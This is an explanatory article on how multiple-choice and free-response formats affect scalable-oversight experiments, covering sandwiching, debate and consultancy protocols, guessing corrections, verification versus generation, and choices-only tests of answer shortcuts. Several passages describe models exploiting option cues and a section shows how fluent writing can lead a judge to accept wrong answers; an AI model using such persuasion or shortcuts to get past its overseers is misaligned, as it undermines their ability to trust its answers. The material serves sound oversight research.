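# Multiple-choice and free-response questions in expert question sets for testing AI oversight

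## Two ways to ask an expert question

Researchers who test AI systems on specialist knowledge use question sets, which are collections of problems in fields such as chemistry, law or mathematics. Each problem comes with a reference answer, which its writer recorded as correct. A researcher can ask the question in two ways. In multiple choice, the answerer sees the text of the question (the stem) and a short list of options, one right and the rest wrong (the distractors). In free response, the answerer sees only the stem and has to produce an answer. A free-response question with one short answer that a grader can check against the reference, such as a number or a name, is an exact-answer question. The choice of format affects any test, and it has particular consequences in research on AI oversight, where experimenters want to know whether a person or a weaker model can tell a stronger model's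 right answers from its wrong ones.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, answered the same physical chemistry problem in multiple-choice and free-response formats. The problem is to find the total change in entropy when 14 grams of nitrogen gas, at 298 kelvin and 1 bar, double in volume in an isothermal reversible expansion, in which the gas stays at one temperature and expands so slowly that it never leaves equilibrium. It comes from MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 questions in 14 fields. According to *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), MMLU-Pro's makers raised the number of options to ten to make guessing less useful.

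The correct answer is 0, because "total" means the entropy change of the gas plus its surroundings. Half a mole of gas doubles in volume, so its entropy rises by nR ln(V₂/V₁) = 0.5 × 8.314 × ln 2, or about 2.88 joules per kelvin. The gas would cool as it expanded if no heat flowed in, and here it takes in about 859 joules from the surroundings. The surroundings give up that heat at 298 kelvin, so their entropy falls by 859/298, again about 2.88 joules per kelvin. The two changes cancel in every reversible process, so a chemist who notices the words "reversible" and "total" can answer without doing the arithmetic.

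Gemma did the arithmetic for the gas but left out the surroundings. Without options, it answered 2.89 J/K. With the ten options in view, it made the same calculation, got 2.88, and chose the nearest option, 3.2 J/K, because 2.88 was not listed. Both answers were wrong. A careful student might have taken the missing 2.88 as a reason to reread the question, but Gemma did not use that clue. The multiple-choice answer is also less informative, because no step in Gemma's working leads to 3.2, and a grader who saw only the chosen letter could not tell that the surroundings had been left out. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, a comparison of 27 models on 15 question sets, reports that the wrong option a model picks is often a poor guide to its actual mistake.

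Nine of the options also carry the unit J/K, while the 0 has no unit. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick answers from the options alone, and it got this item right. They attribute its success to the missing unit. That is plausible, but a single item cannot show which cue the model used. The 0 is also the shortest option, the only one without a decimal point and the only one that is neither a gain nor a loss, and a random guess would be right one time in ten. In a different example from Chandak and colleagues, DeepSeek v3 chose the correct answer to an MMLU-Pro question from a list, then failed when given only the stem.

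### Questions that the judge cannot answer alone

Gemma's answer of 2.89 J/K shows what makes oversight hard. The formula is real, the numbers are right, and a reader who never studied thermodynamics would see nothing wrong. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. Experiments on this problem can't score the supervisor if nobody can tell whether the model's answer is right. The usual solution is to choose questions that some people can answer, and to keep those people out of the experiment until the end.

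Ajeya Cotra proposed a design of this kind in 2021 under the name sandwiching, and Bowman and colleagues worked it out in detail. It tests whether non-experts can match experts with the help of a model whose ability lies between that of the two groups. The non-experts understand the task and want the right result, but lack some knowledge or skill the task requires. They may work with the model however they like, but may not consult the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts assess the outcome at the end of each round. In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model that has learned from both research and misinformation, without consulting clinicians or textbooks. If a method works in such a test, there is some reason to trust it in cases where no expert exists.

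This design does not require exam questions. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to people who describe software in plain language and cannot check what the model builds. Researchers adopted exam questions because they save labour. Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with the stored answers to an existing test. They gave multiple choice as an example of a task that allows this, since a researcher can score it reliably without an expert. They acknowledged that leaving experts out of the experiment makes it harder to say how good the best possible supervision would have been. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also used stored answers, and replaced the non-experts with weaker language models because these are cheaper and faster to study.

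The judge is the person or weaker model that must decide which answer is right, or whether a given answer is right. A question is usable only if the judge does badly on it alone, which is not always easy to arrange. Bowman and colleagues hired five people for each of two tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, one person scored 84% without help, against 57% for the other four. On the second task, one person scored 89%, against 49% for the others. The researchers excluded both high scorers from the results because a participant who already knows the material cannot show whether the model's help was useful.

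An oversight method can wrongly get credit for what the judge already knew. To reduce this risk, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, wrote questions about ten scientific and technological developments that few members of the public know about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They also recorded each judge's beliefs before and after the experiment. Kenton and colleagues instead had the judge model answer the same questions unassisted, as a baseline.

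The model also needs to get some questions wrong. If it were always right, the judge could agree with it every time, and the experiment would measure only the judge's willingness to agree. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) therefore uses expert-level problems on which leading models still make mistakes. Such problems are getting scarce. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, surveyed the available question sets and found that most either were saturated, with models scoring near the maximum, or had unreliable answer keys. They chose competitive programming and abstract grid puzzles, where a program can check the result.

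### Debate and consultancy

Much of this research compares two protocols, or fixed procedures for helping a judge. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue against each other before the judge, in the hope that each will expose the flaws in the other's case. In consultancy, which Julian Michael and colleagues introduced in 2023 as a baseline for debate, one model argues for one answer, and in most versions the judge can question it. Consultancy is also close to everyday use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as the judge.

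Multiple choice suits these protocols because the answer options give the models positions to argue for. Kenton and colleagues reduced each question in existing multiple-choice sets to the correct option and one randomly chosen distractor. In debate, each model defends one of the two. In consultancy, the experimenters assign a single model the correct answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. On the nitrogen problem, one debater might defend 0 and the other 3.2 J/K, and the judge would have to recognize that only one of them had accounted for the surroundings.

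A model assigned a side may have to defend an answer it would never have given. In "open" consultancy, the model picks the answer itself. Elasky and colleagues consider this the fairer comparison for debate, since making models argue for wrong answers artificially weakens ordinary consultancy. Their own protocol, proposer-critic debate, needs no list of options. One model writes an answer, another says whether it agrees and why, and the judge decides whether the answer is right. Under this protocol, a judge could assess Gemma's answer of 2.89 J/K exactly as written.

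### The main question sets

*QuALITY*, one of three question sets that recur in this literature or serve as models for it, tests reading rather than expertise. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) collected 6,737 four-option questions on stories and articles of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They preferred multiple choice because they saw no reliable way to grade free text automatically. Groups of three readers with no time limit, answering by vote, matched the reference answer 93.5% of the time. On about half the questions, most readers given 45 seconds per question answered incorrectly. Any fluent adult can therefore become the "expert" by reading the passage, so oversight researchers create the knowledge gap by limiting access to the text. Bowman and colleagues gave people five minutes with a text that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, and Kenton and colleagues hid the passage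 from the judge while the debaters quoted from it.

GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, relies on an existing gap in knowledge between experts and non-experts. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as a set of 448 four-option questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. Skilled non-experts with free use of the web spent more than half an hour per question on average and got 34% right, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. People who held or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field got 65%. A subset called GPQA Diamond keeps the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts did not. Trained specialists missed about a third of the full set, so outside Diamond a reference answer may rest more on the writer's word than on agreement among experts.

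GPQA's creators intended it for oversight research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) quotes their hope that its difficulty "should enable realistic scalable oversight experiments", but raises an objection. Across a range of chat models, GPQA scores had a 77.7% correlation with a general measure of capability, and QuALITY scores had an 88.8% correlation. A better score on either set is therefore mostly a sign of a more capable model, which is a good reason not to present such scores as progress in safety. The objection is weaker against experiments that use the questions to test oversight, because these measure a judge's accuracy with and without help, whereas Ren and colleagues correlated the scores of models answering by themselves.

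*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, consists mostly of questions that require an exact answer, with a minority in multiple choice. Its 2,500 questions cover over a hundred subjects and came from nearly a thousand contributors. One question is how many paired tendons a certain small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, and the answer must be a number. The rules required short answers that are easy to verify and excluded open-ended questions.

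### What each format gives up

Multiple-choice options fix what counts as an answer, so a researcher can grade by comparing letters, cover subjects in which a correct reply might take many forms, and assign opposing answers to two debaters. They also show the correct answer to both the model and the judge. A model can work backward from the list, eliminate unlikely options, or notice that one lacks a unit, and a judge may be able to do the same. Removing the options prevents this but can make the question ambiguous. Chandak and colleagues found that many stems depend on their options to show how specific an answer should be. For example, Humanity's Last Exam has an item that asks which of five classes of graph is "well-behaved", and without the list a mathematician could name any number of classes that fit. Free-response questions also need a grader who can recognise a correct answer in unfamiliar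 words, such as "none, because the process is reversible" when the reference answer is 0.

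## The theory of choosing versus producing an answer

Answer options change a test in two ways. They let an answerer who knows nothing score points by guessing, and they require the answerer to tell a right answer from wrong ones instead of finding one. The first effect can be calculated with elementary probability. To analyze the second, researchers borrow from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that compares how hard problems are.

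### The arithmetic of guessing

Suppose an answerer knows the answers to a share k of the questions and picks at random on the rest. With m options per question, one of them right, the expected score s is

s = k + (1 − k)/m

A researcher who has only the score can turn the formula round to recover the share known:

k = (ms − 1)/(m − 1)

Both formulas assume that the answerer either knows the answer or has no idea. A random free-response answer is almost never right, so under this assumption the free-response score is about k.

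On GPQA's four-option questions, for example, non-experts scored 34% and experts 65%. If people either know an answer or guess at random, the non-experts knew (4 × 0.34 − 1)/3, or 12%, of the answers, and the experts knew 53%. The first formula uses these shares to predict each group's score in any other format.

| Format | Non-experts | Experts | Gap in points | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
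| Free response | 12% | 53% | 41 | 9.8 |
| Ten options | 21% | 58% | 37 | 8.2 |
| Four options | 34% | 65% | 31 | 6.5 |
| Two options | 56% | 77% | 21 | 4.5 |

The gap is multiplied by 1 − 1/m, because guessing helps most those who know least. The last column assumes that each group answers 200 questions. A standard error is the typical amount by which chance would move the gap if the researchers reran the test with new questions of the same kind. For two groups with scores p₁ and p₂, it is the square root of [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/200, or about 4.8 points with four options.

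Even 4.5 standard errors is far more than chance would produce, so two options are enough to tell these experts from these non-experts. But the benefit of an oversight method may well be small, and a test with two options can miss a small difference. Suppose that help from a model raises the share of answers the non-experts know from 12% to 22%. In free response their score rises by 10 points, or 2.7 standard errors, which few researchers would attribute to chance. With four options it rises by 7.5 points, or 1.6 standard errors. With two it rises by 5 points, or about one standard error, which is indistinguishable from noise. To reach 2.7 standard errors with two options, the researchers would need about 1,400 questions per group, three times as many as GPQA contains.

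### Ruling options out

People are seldom in either of the formula's two states. A biologist facing a chemistry question may see that one option has the wrong sign and another is far too large, and still have no idea which of the other two is right. Someone who guesses after ruling out one of four options has a one-in-three chance of being right, and ruling out two raises the chance to one in two.

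Partial knowledge of this kind can account for a whole score. A non-expert might be unable to produce any of the answers unprompted, but able to rule out two distractors on 24% of the questions, one on 36% and none on the remaining 40%. Her expected score would be 0.24/2 + 0.36/3 + 0.40/4 = 0.34, which matches the non-experts' 34%. The formula would estimate that she knows 12% of the answers, yet she would score zero in free response. An expert who knows 40% of the answers, and can narrow another 30% of the questions to two options and the last 30% to three, would have an expected score of 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.65, which matches the experts' 65%. The formula would estimate that this expert knows 53% of the answers.

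The formula's error has limits if nobody holds a false belief and nobody ever rules out all three distractors. Accuracy on the questions a person cannot answer outright then lies between a quarter and a half. Under these assumptions, a score of 34% is consistent with knowing the answers to anywhere from 0 to 12% of the questions, and a score of 65% with knowing 30% to 53%. The gap between the groups in free response could therefore be anywhere from 18 to 53 points. The table's figure of 41 is one value in that range, and there is no reason to prefer it based on the scores alone.

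False beliefs have the opposite effect. An answerer who is sure of a distractor does worse than a blind guesser, who sometimes picks the right option by accident. Once Gemma had calculated 2.88 on the nitrogen problem, its chance of choosing 0 was much lower than the one in ten used in the formula. Experts who know 60% of the answers, are confidently wrong about 20% and guess blindly on the other 20% would also score 65%.

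Partial knowledge matters more when experimenters reduce a question to the right answer and one randomly chosen distractor, as Kenton and colleagues did. Someone who can rule out one of the original three distractors will see that distractor a third of the time and answer correctly. The rest of the time she guesses, so her accuracy is 1/3 + (2/3)(1/2) = 2/3.

| Distractors the answerer can rule out, of three | Accuracy with all four options | Accuracy with the right answer and one random distractor |
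|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 50% |
| One | 33% | 67% |
| Two | 50% | 83% |
| All three | 100% | 100% |

The non-expert who knows nothing outright would therefore score 64% on two-option questions, while the all-or-nothing formula predicts 56%. A judge who starts at 64% can gain at most 36 points from any protocol. Experimenters will see this higher baseline if they test the unaided judge on the same pairs of options, but they will underestimate what the judge knows if they work from a published four-option score instead.

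### Correcting a score for guessing

Educators corrected test scores for guessing long before anyone tested a language model. *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)* (Frary, 1988) explains the classical method to teachers. It subtracts the number of wrong answers divided by m − 1 from the number of right answers, and ignores questions left blank. A blind guesser facing four options gets about one question right for every three wrong, so the correction removes one right answer, presumed lucky, for every three wrong ones. On 200 four-option questions, non-experts with 68 right and 132 wrong score 68 − 132/3 = 24, or 12%. When nobody leaves a blank, the correction is the same calculation as the formula for k.

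It therefore fails in the same way. In one of Frary's examples, an examinee knows none of the answers to 15 four-option questions but can eliminate one distractor on each. She should get 5 right and 10 wrong, and the corrected score is 5 − 10/3, or 1⅔, when a score for knowledge alone would be zero. With 24 five-option questions and two distractors eliminated on each, she gains 4 points. For four options the whole error fits in one line. If b is the share of questions narrowed to two options, c the share narrowed to three, and w the share on which the answerer is confidently wrong, then

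corrected score = k + b/3 + c/9 − w/3

Only k belongs in a free-response score. The other terms may cancel, but there is no reason to expect them to. For this reason, Frary calls "correction for guessing" a severe misnomer and warns against treating a corrected score as the score on a comparable fill-in-the-blank test.

The correction also doesn't recover the precision lost to guessing. If everyone answers every question, it multiplies all scores by the same factor and shifts them by the same amount, so the ranking of answerers doesn't change. In the GPQA example, it turns the 31-point gap back into 41 points, but it also enlarges the standard error by a third, so the gap is still 6.5 standard errors wide.

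The correction can change how answerers behave if they hear about it beforehand. A blind guess among four options now gains nothing on average, since a one-in-four chance of winning a point is offset by a three-in-four chance of losing a third of a point. Anyone who can eliminate an option still gains on average by guessing. A heavier penalty discourages that too. If each wrong answer loses a full point, guessing between two options gains nothing on average, and the score comes closer to k. Simulations by Espinosa and Gardeazabal (2010), in *Optimal Correction for Guessing in Multiple-Choice Tests*, favour a fairly high penalty, whether knowledge is all or nothing or partial. They found that penalties put cautious people at a disadvantage, but that this effect is small compared with the measurement error that penalties prevent. Frary is less enthusiastic, because he found that the benefits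 and harms were mostly slight in studies of real examinees.

People may also not guess in the way the correction assumes. Andra and Magnano analysed mathematics questions from University of Turin entrance tests, which did not penalise wrong answers, and found no evidence of systematic guessing. A candidate who is stuck presumably picks whatever looks most likely to her, which may be better or worse than guessing at random, depending on whether her hunches are sound.

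Another approach is to measure partial knowledge instead of trying to subtract it. In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) recommend borrowing methods for this from education. In probability scoring, the answerer gives a confidence for every option. In elimination scoring, she crosses out the options she is sure are wrong. Schools rarely use either method, partly because they make students anxious, but Balepur and colleagues do not consider this an obstacle with language models. Elimination scoring would reveal the non-expert who scored 34% without knowing anything, because she would have crossed out some options but narrowed hardly any question to a single answer. But the method depends on answerers judging their own certainty well, and a confident mistake like Gemma's would still look like knowledge until someone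 checked the answer key.

### Choosing, checking, producing and matching

So far the only fault of the options has been that they help people guess. Chandak and colleagues make a more basic point, which is that an answerer with options in view is performing a different task. They define four tasks, each for a given question:

- Discrimination: given one correct answer and some wrong ones, pick the correct one.
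- Verification: given a single response, decide whether it is correct.
- Generation: given nothing but the question, produce a correct answer.
- Matching: given a response and a reference answer, decide whether the two are equivalent in the context of the question.

One way to compare the tasks is to imagine an oracle for each, a device that always performs that task correctly. If an oracle for one task is enough to perform a second task, the first is at least as hard as the second.

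A verification oracle is enough for discrimination, since one can submit the options in turn and pick the one it accepts. Ten options take at most nine calls, because if nine are wrong, the tenth must be right. A discrimination oracle is not enough for verification, because its definition assumes that one of the options is correct. Suppose someone wants to check Gemma's answer of 2.89 J/K and offers it to a discrimination oracle alongside 3.2 J/K. Both are wrong, and the definition doesn't specify what the oracle does in that case, so they can't conclude that 2.89 J/K is correct if the oracle picks it.

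The result of Chandak and colleagues holds only when the question stays fixed and the options are answers to it. Otherwise, one could ask the oracle a new question, "Is 2.89 J/K the right answer to the nitrogen problem?", with "yes" and "no" as the options. One of those must be right, so an oracle that could discriminate on every question could also verify. The fixed-question comparison is still the one that matters in practice, because real judges are not oracles, and a person who can choose between 0 and 3.2 may have no idea whether 2.89 is right when shown it alone.

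Researchers can use an existing multiple-choice set to test verification directly. Chandak and colleagues describe a version in which the model sees each option separately and gets credit for the question only if it accepts the right one and rejects all the others. Guessing helps much less in this version, since someone who flipped a coin for each option would pass one question in 16 with four options and one in 1,024 with ten.

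### When producing an answer is the harder task

If a question has exactly one correct answer, an oracle for generation can also verify a response, by producing the answer for comparison. (If the answer can take several forms, such as "0" and "no change", the comparison also needs a matching oracle.) Using a verification oracle to generate the answer takes much more work, because the only general method is to submit candidates one after another until the oracle accepts one. This could take a million calls for a whole number of up to six digits and a trillion for one of up to twelve, and the count grows exponentially with the length of the answer. Chandak and colleagues conclude that, if P ≠ NP, generation is harder than verification when the answer is unique.

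P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, gives the example of splitting a large number into its prime factors. As far as anyone knows, finding the factors is hard, but anyone can check a proposed set by multiplying them. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it, so the conclusion that generating a solution can be harder than checking one depends on that assumption.

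A proof of whether P equals NP would not settle much about exam questions, because P and NP describe how effort grows as problems get larger without limit. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, points out in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that the two classes might be equal through an algorithm too slow to use. They might also differ even though existing programs solve the cases people care about well.

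The more serious difficulty is that the answers to many expert questions can't be checked on their own, as a list of prime factors can. To verify the answer 0 to the nitrogen problem, a chemist has to work out the entropy change of the gas and of the surroundings, which means solving the problem and comparing answers. For questions like this, verification takes about as much work as generation, and in tests on MMLU-Pro and on mathematics problems, Chandak and colleagues found that models scored about the same on both. Written working can make checking easier, but only up to a point. To fault Gemma's working, a judge would have to notice that a line is missing.

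### When many answers are right

Generating an answer gets easier when a question has more than one correct answer, because the answerer needs to find only one. Chandak and colleagues compare this to throwing a dart at a larger board. Someone who draws candidates at random and submits each to a verification oracle will need a hundred tries on average if one candidate in a hundred is correct, but only two if half are. Verification may get no easier, because the judge has to rule correctly on any response, including ones close to the boundary between right and wrong.

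Their example comes from graph theory, where a graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if they are the same apart from the labels on the points. Anybody can produce two graphs that are not isomorphic by drawing one with three lines and another with four. But it can be very hard to tell whether two large graphs with equal numbers of points and lines are isomorphic. Chandak and colleagues call this problem NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as everything in NP. That is a mistake, because nobody has shown it to be NP-hard, and László Babai has found an algorithm for it whose running time grows only a little faster than the limit for P. The example still works without that claim, because producing a non-isomorphic pair is easier than checking an arbitrary pair.

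The number of right answers does not alone determine how hard a question is to grade. "Name an odd number" has infinitely many right answers, but a grader can check any of them by looking at the last digit.

Graphs also show that matching can be the wrong way to grade. Suppose the task is to draw a graph in which the shortest route between two marked points has five steps. A short program can verify any attempt by measuring the route. A grader who matches has to test whether the attempt is isomorphic to a reference graph. An attempt that fails this test could still be correct, because countless graphs satisfy the task, so the reference would have to list them all. It is similarly hard to decide whether two proofs of a theorem are equivalent. Matching is usually easy when the answer is single and short. The grader often only has to convert units or recognise a paraphrase, and doesn't need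 to know how to solve the problem.

This difference in difficulty makes oversight experiments possible. The researcher only has to match an answer to the reference, while the judge, who has no reference, must discriminate between answers or verify one.

### What the judge has to do

In a debate with supplied options, the judge knows that one of the two debaters is defending the right answer, so she only has to discriminate between them. In a proposer-critic debate, she has to verify the proposed answer. Discriminating is easier, as the nitrogen problem shows. Suppose the judge is confident only that 3.2 J/K is wrong. If the choice is between 3.2 and 0, she can pick 0 without having thought about the surroundings. If a model has simply proposed 0, knowing that 3.2 is wrong doesn't help her verify it.

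Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, can quantify the advantage. Suppose the judge forms an impression of how convincing each answer is, and these impressions vary randomly, following a normal distribution with a mean of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, and a standard deviation of 1. If she sees one right and one wrong answer and picks the more convincing, she is right 76% of the time. If she sees a single answer that is equally likely to be right or wrong, her best policy is to accept it when her impression exceeds 0.5, which makes her right 69% of the time. She is equally perceptive in both cases, but in the second she has one impression to go on instead of two, and she needs a cut-off.

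A fixed cut-off also leaves a judge of single answers vulnerable to persuasive writing. Suppose a model writes so fluently that every answer, right or wrong, seems one unit more convincing. A judge who compares two such answers is still right 76% of the time, because both gain equally. A judge who rules on single answers and keeps the old cut-off now accepts 93% of the right ones but also 69% of the wrong ones, and her accuracy falls to 62%. In a real debate the two sides may not gain equally from good writing, so comparing answers does not always give this protection. Even so, a result from an experiment in which the judge chose between two answers may not hold when she sees only one.

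Free response stops the answerer from guessing, but a judge who must say "right" or "wrong" can still guess. If the model answers 65% of the questions correctly, a judge who accepts every answer scores 65% without reading any of them. Researchers can account for this by showing the judge equal numbers of right and wrong answers, or by reporting separately how often the judge accepts each kind.

Discrimination is still worth testing. Balepur and colleagues object that multiple choice measures validation, the ability to assess given answers, and so shows little about whether a model can write good ones, but a judge's job is to assess answers. Whether a judge needs to compare answers or verify a single one depends on how people will use the model, and both uses occur. From an earlier analysis of requests to ChatGPT, Balepur and colleagues estimate that at most 4.3% ask for an evaluation of something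 and 2.9% for a comparison. But someone who gets a single reply from a model has to verify it, with no guarantee that they have been shown a right answer.

### The size of the effects

All these arguments indicate the direction of the difference between the formats, but not its size. Frary illustrates this with a spelling test. If an examinee correctly writes 85 of 100 words drawn at random from a list of 1,000, we can reasonably estimate that she can spell about 850 words on the list. Scores will be higher on a multiple-choice version because she can guess and will recognise some spellings that she could not have produced. Frary thinks no theory can predict the size of the increase, and that only an experiment can measure it.

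The same holds for expert questions. Even on generous assumptions, the free-response gap on GPQA could lie anywhere between 18 and 53 points, depending on how often people can eliminate a distractor and how often they are sure of a wrong one. Both rates vary with the particular distractors and people. When Chandak and colleagues removed the options from GPQA Diamond, the models' accuracy dropped by over 20%, a figure nobody could have calculated from the number of options.

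## Tests in which models see the options but not the question

A researcher can measure how much the options reveal about the correct answer by showing a model the options without the question. For example, if a question asks for the entropy change of 14 grams of nitrogen, the model might see only a 0 with no unit and nine figures in joules per kelvin. It can't calculate the answer from those, though it may pick the correct option, 0, by luck. Over a thousand questions, luck alone would produce a score close to chance, so a score well above chance suggests that the options carry information about which of them is right.

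The choices-only test has four steps:

1. Delete the stem of each question and keep the options.
2. Shuffle the options, so that the right one is equally likely to be in any position.
3. Ask the model to pick the option most likely to be correct.
4. Compare its accuracy with the chance level, which is 25% for four options and 10% for ten.

Shuffling matters because many models favour one answer position. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) gave models only the options from a Ukrainian exam for appellate judge candidates, in the order the examiners had printed them. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, scored 29.2% on 8,128 questions, too far above the 25% expected from guessing to be explained by chance. But it answered A 92% of the time, and A was correct for 29% of the questions. Ovcharov subtracted the score this habit alone would produce, which left half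 a percentage point.

Another way to remove the habit is to put the right option in each of the four positions in turn. If a model's choices don't depend on what the options mean, its four accuracies add up to 100% and so average 25%, however strongly it favors some positions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 12% of the time when the right option came first and 65% when it came last. It favored the last position, but its average across all four was 36%, so its choices also depended on what the options said. To check the method, Ovcharov ran the test on a Swiss law set whose options only refer to statements in the stem, such as "i and iii". Sonnet and GPT-5.6 both scored 22.8%, so neither got useful information from the options.

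### Prompting a model and training one

The idea comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) traces it to three papers from 2018, in which classifiers trained on the second sentence alone beat chance, even though the task makes no sense without the first.

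Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, applied the idea to multiple-choice questions, prompting models instead of training them. They showed four open models between 5 and 25 solved examples, then asked for answers from the options alone. The questions came from MMLU, from ARC, a set of school science questions, and from HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most sensible continuation of an everyday description. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, the model did significantly better than the majority baseline, which is the score for always giving the letter that is most often right. LLaMA-2 70B had the largest margin, scoring 58.5% on HellaSwag, 33 points above the baseline.

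In the trained version of the test, a researcher fits a classifier to the options of some of the questions, with the right ones marked, and tests it on the rest. Chandak and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. They used a question set's own training portion if it had one, and otherwise trained on a random half of the questions and tested on the other half. The last column of the table shows the results after the classical correction for guessing, which puts sets with different numbers of options on one scale.

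| Question set | Content | Choices-only accuracy | Chance level | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exams in 57 subjects | 39% | 25% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | Graduate questions in 285 fields | 34% | 10% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | MMLU expanded to ten options | 41% | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro | Questions about images | 51% | 10% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 83% | 50% | 66% |
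| HellaSwag | Continuations of everyday descriptions | 87% | 25% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | A corrected subset of HellaSwag | 93% | 25% | 91% |

MMLU and MMLU-Pro have similar raw scores, but the corrected score for MMLU-Pro is nearly twice that for MMLU. On MMMU-Pro, the classifier saw neither the question nor the image. The classifier scored 61% when Chandak and colleagues tested it on an imitation of MMLU that a language model had written from source documents.

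Models score much higher from the options alone after training than when only prompted. Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when Chandak and colleagues asked it to choose, and 41% after training. The two methods can even rank two question sets in opposite order. GoldenSwag's makers selected its questions to reduce the flaws in HellaSwag, and prompted models do score lower on it from the options alone, but the trained classifier scored higher on it than on HellaSwag.

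The right version for an oversight experiment depends on whether the judge gets feedback. A person who reads each question once and never sees the answer key is in roughly the same position as a prompted model. A judge model trained on hundreds of debates with outcomes marked right or wrong could learn the same patterns as Chandak and colleagues' classifier.

### How a model can choose without the question

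A high score could mean that the model has memorised the test. To check, Balepur and colleagues showed their models the question with four copies of the right answer, or with four blank options, and asked for a letter. Only a model that remembered the letter could do well, and the models hardly ever beat the majority baseline. This check would miss a model that had trained on the questions with the options in another order. Ovcharov tested for memory of the wording by hiding one distractor and asking the model to supply it. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact words in 8.6% of cases, so it may have seen some of the exam. But when it saw only the options, it did no better on those questions than on the other questions.

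Without the question, some models pick the odd one out. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) describes an ARC question about which object best demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Shown only these options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because it was the only item that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, Gemini chose the glass bottle.

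Other successes depend on knowledge of the subject. One of Ovcharov's questions is about what a child under 14 may do independently, and its options include "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions". Ukraine's Civil Code uses only the first phrase, so someone who knows the code can choose between them without reading the question. Surface features revealed little about the answers in this exam, where always picking the longest option would score 27.8%.

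A model may also guess the question from the options. Given the options Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, it might guess that the question was about recycling and choose the can. This possibility is central to the dispute over choices-only scores, because a model that works out the question and answers it has done much of what the examiner wanted.

### Reasoning models and the missing question

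Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers can read these to study how models choose an option without seeing the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners*, Balepur and colleagues tested 12 models on a thousand questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, with and without reasoning. Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and question set when the models saw the question, but in only 15 when they saw just the options. Longer reasoning added little. All the models scored well above chance without the question, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. On SuperGPQA, a few models that answered without reasoning did almost as well without the question as with it, which casts doubt on what their ordinary scores on that set measure. Reasoning widened the gap between their scores with and without the question.

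Ovcharov found a similar pattern on a sample of 400 questions. Asking Sonnet 4.6 to think step by step raised its accuracy from 74% to 81% when it could read the question. With only the options, its accuracy went from 34% to 39%, a change within the range of noise.

Balepur and colleagues then read a sample of the models' reasoning and compared the questions the models had guessed with the real ones. On ARC, the guessed question had the same meaning as the real one in 83% of cases where the model chose the right option, and in 9% of cases where it chose a wrong one. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%. They conclude that answering correctly without the question is often less worrying than it looks.

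The comparison is weaker than those percentages suggest. A question built around the right option will tend to resemble the original, whether or not the model used that question to choose the option. A model that chose the soda can for some other reason, and then made up a question to fit, would probably also come up with something about recycling. The written reasoning may also leave out what decided the answer. The researchers ran three checks for this and found no sign of it, but they treat the reasoning only as soft evidence.

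In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) used the idea to count shortcuts more strictly, in response to Chandak and colleagues. Three models see only the options, vote on an answer and guess the question. An item counts as having a shortcut only if the vote is right and the guessed question differs from the real one. This reduced the share of suspect items in TruthfulQA from 83% to 6%. The share was 12% for both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, although the trained classifier had been able to exploit MMLU-Pro much more than MMLU.

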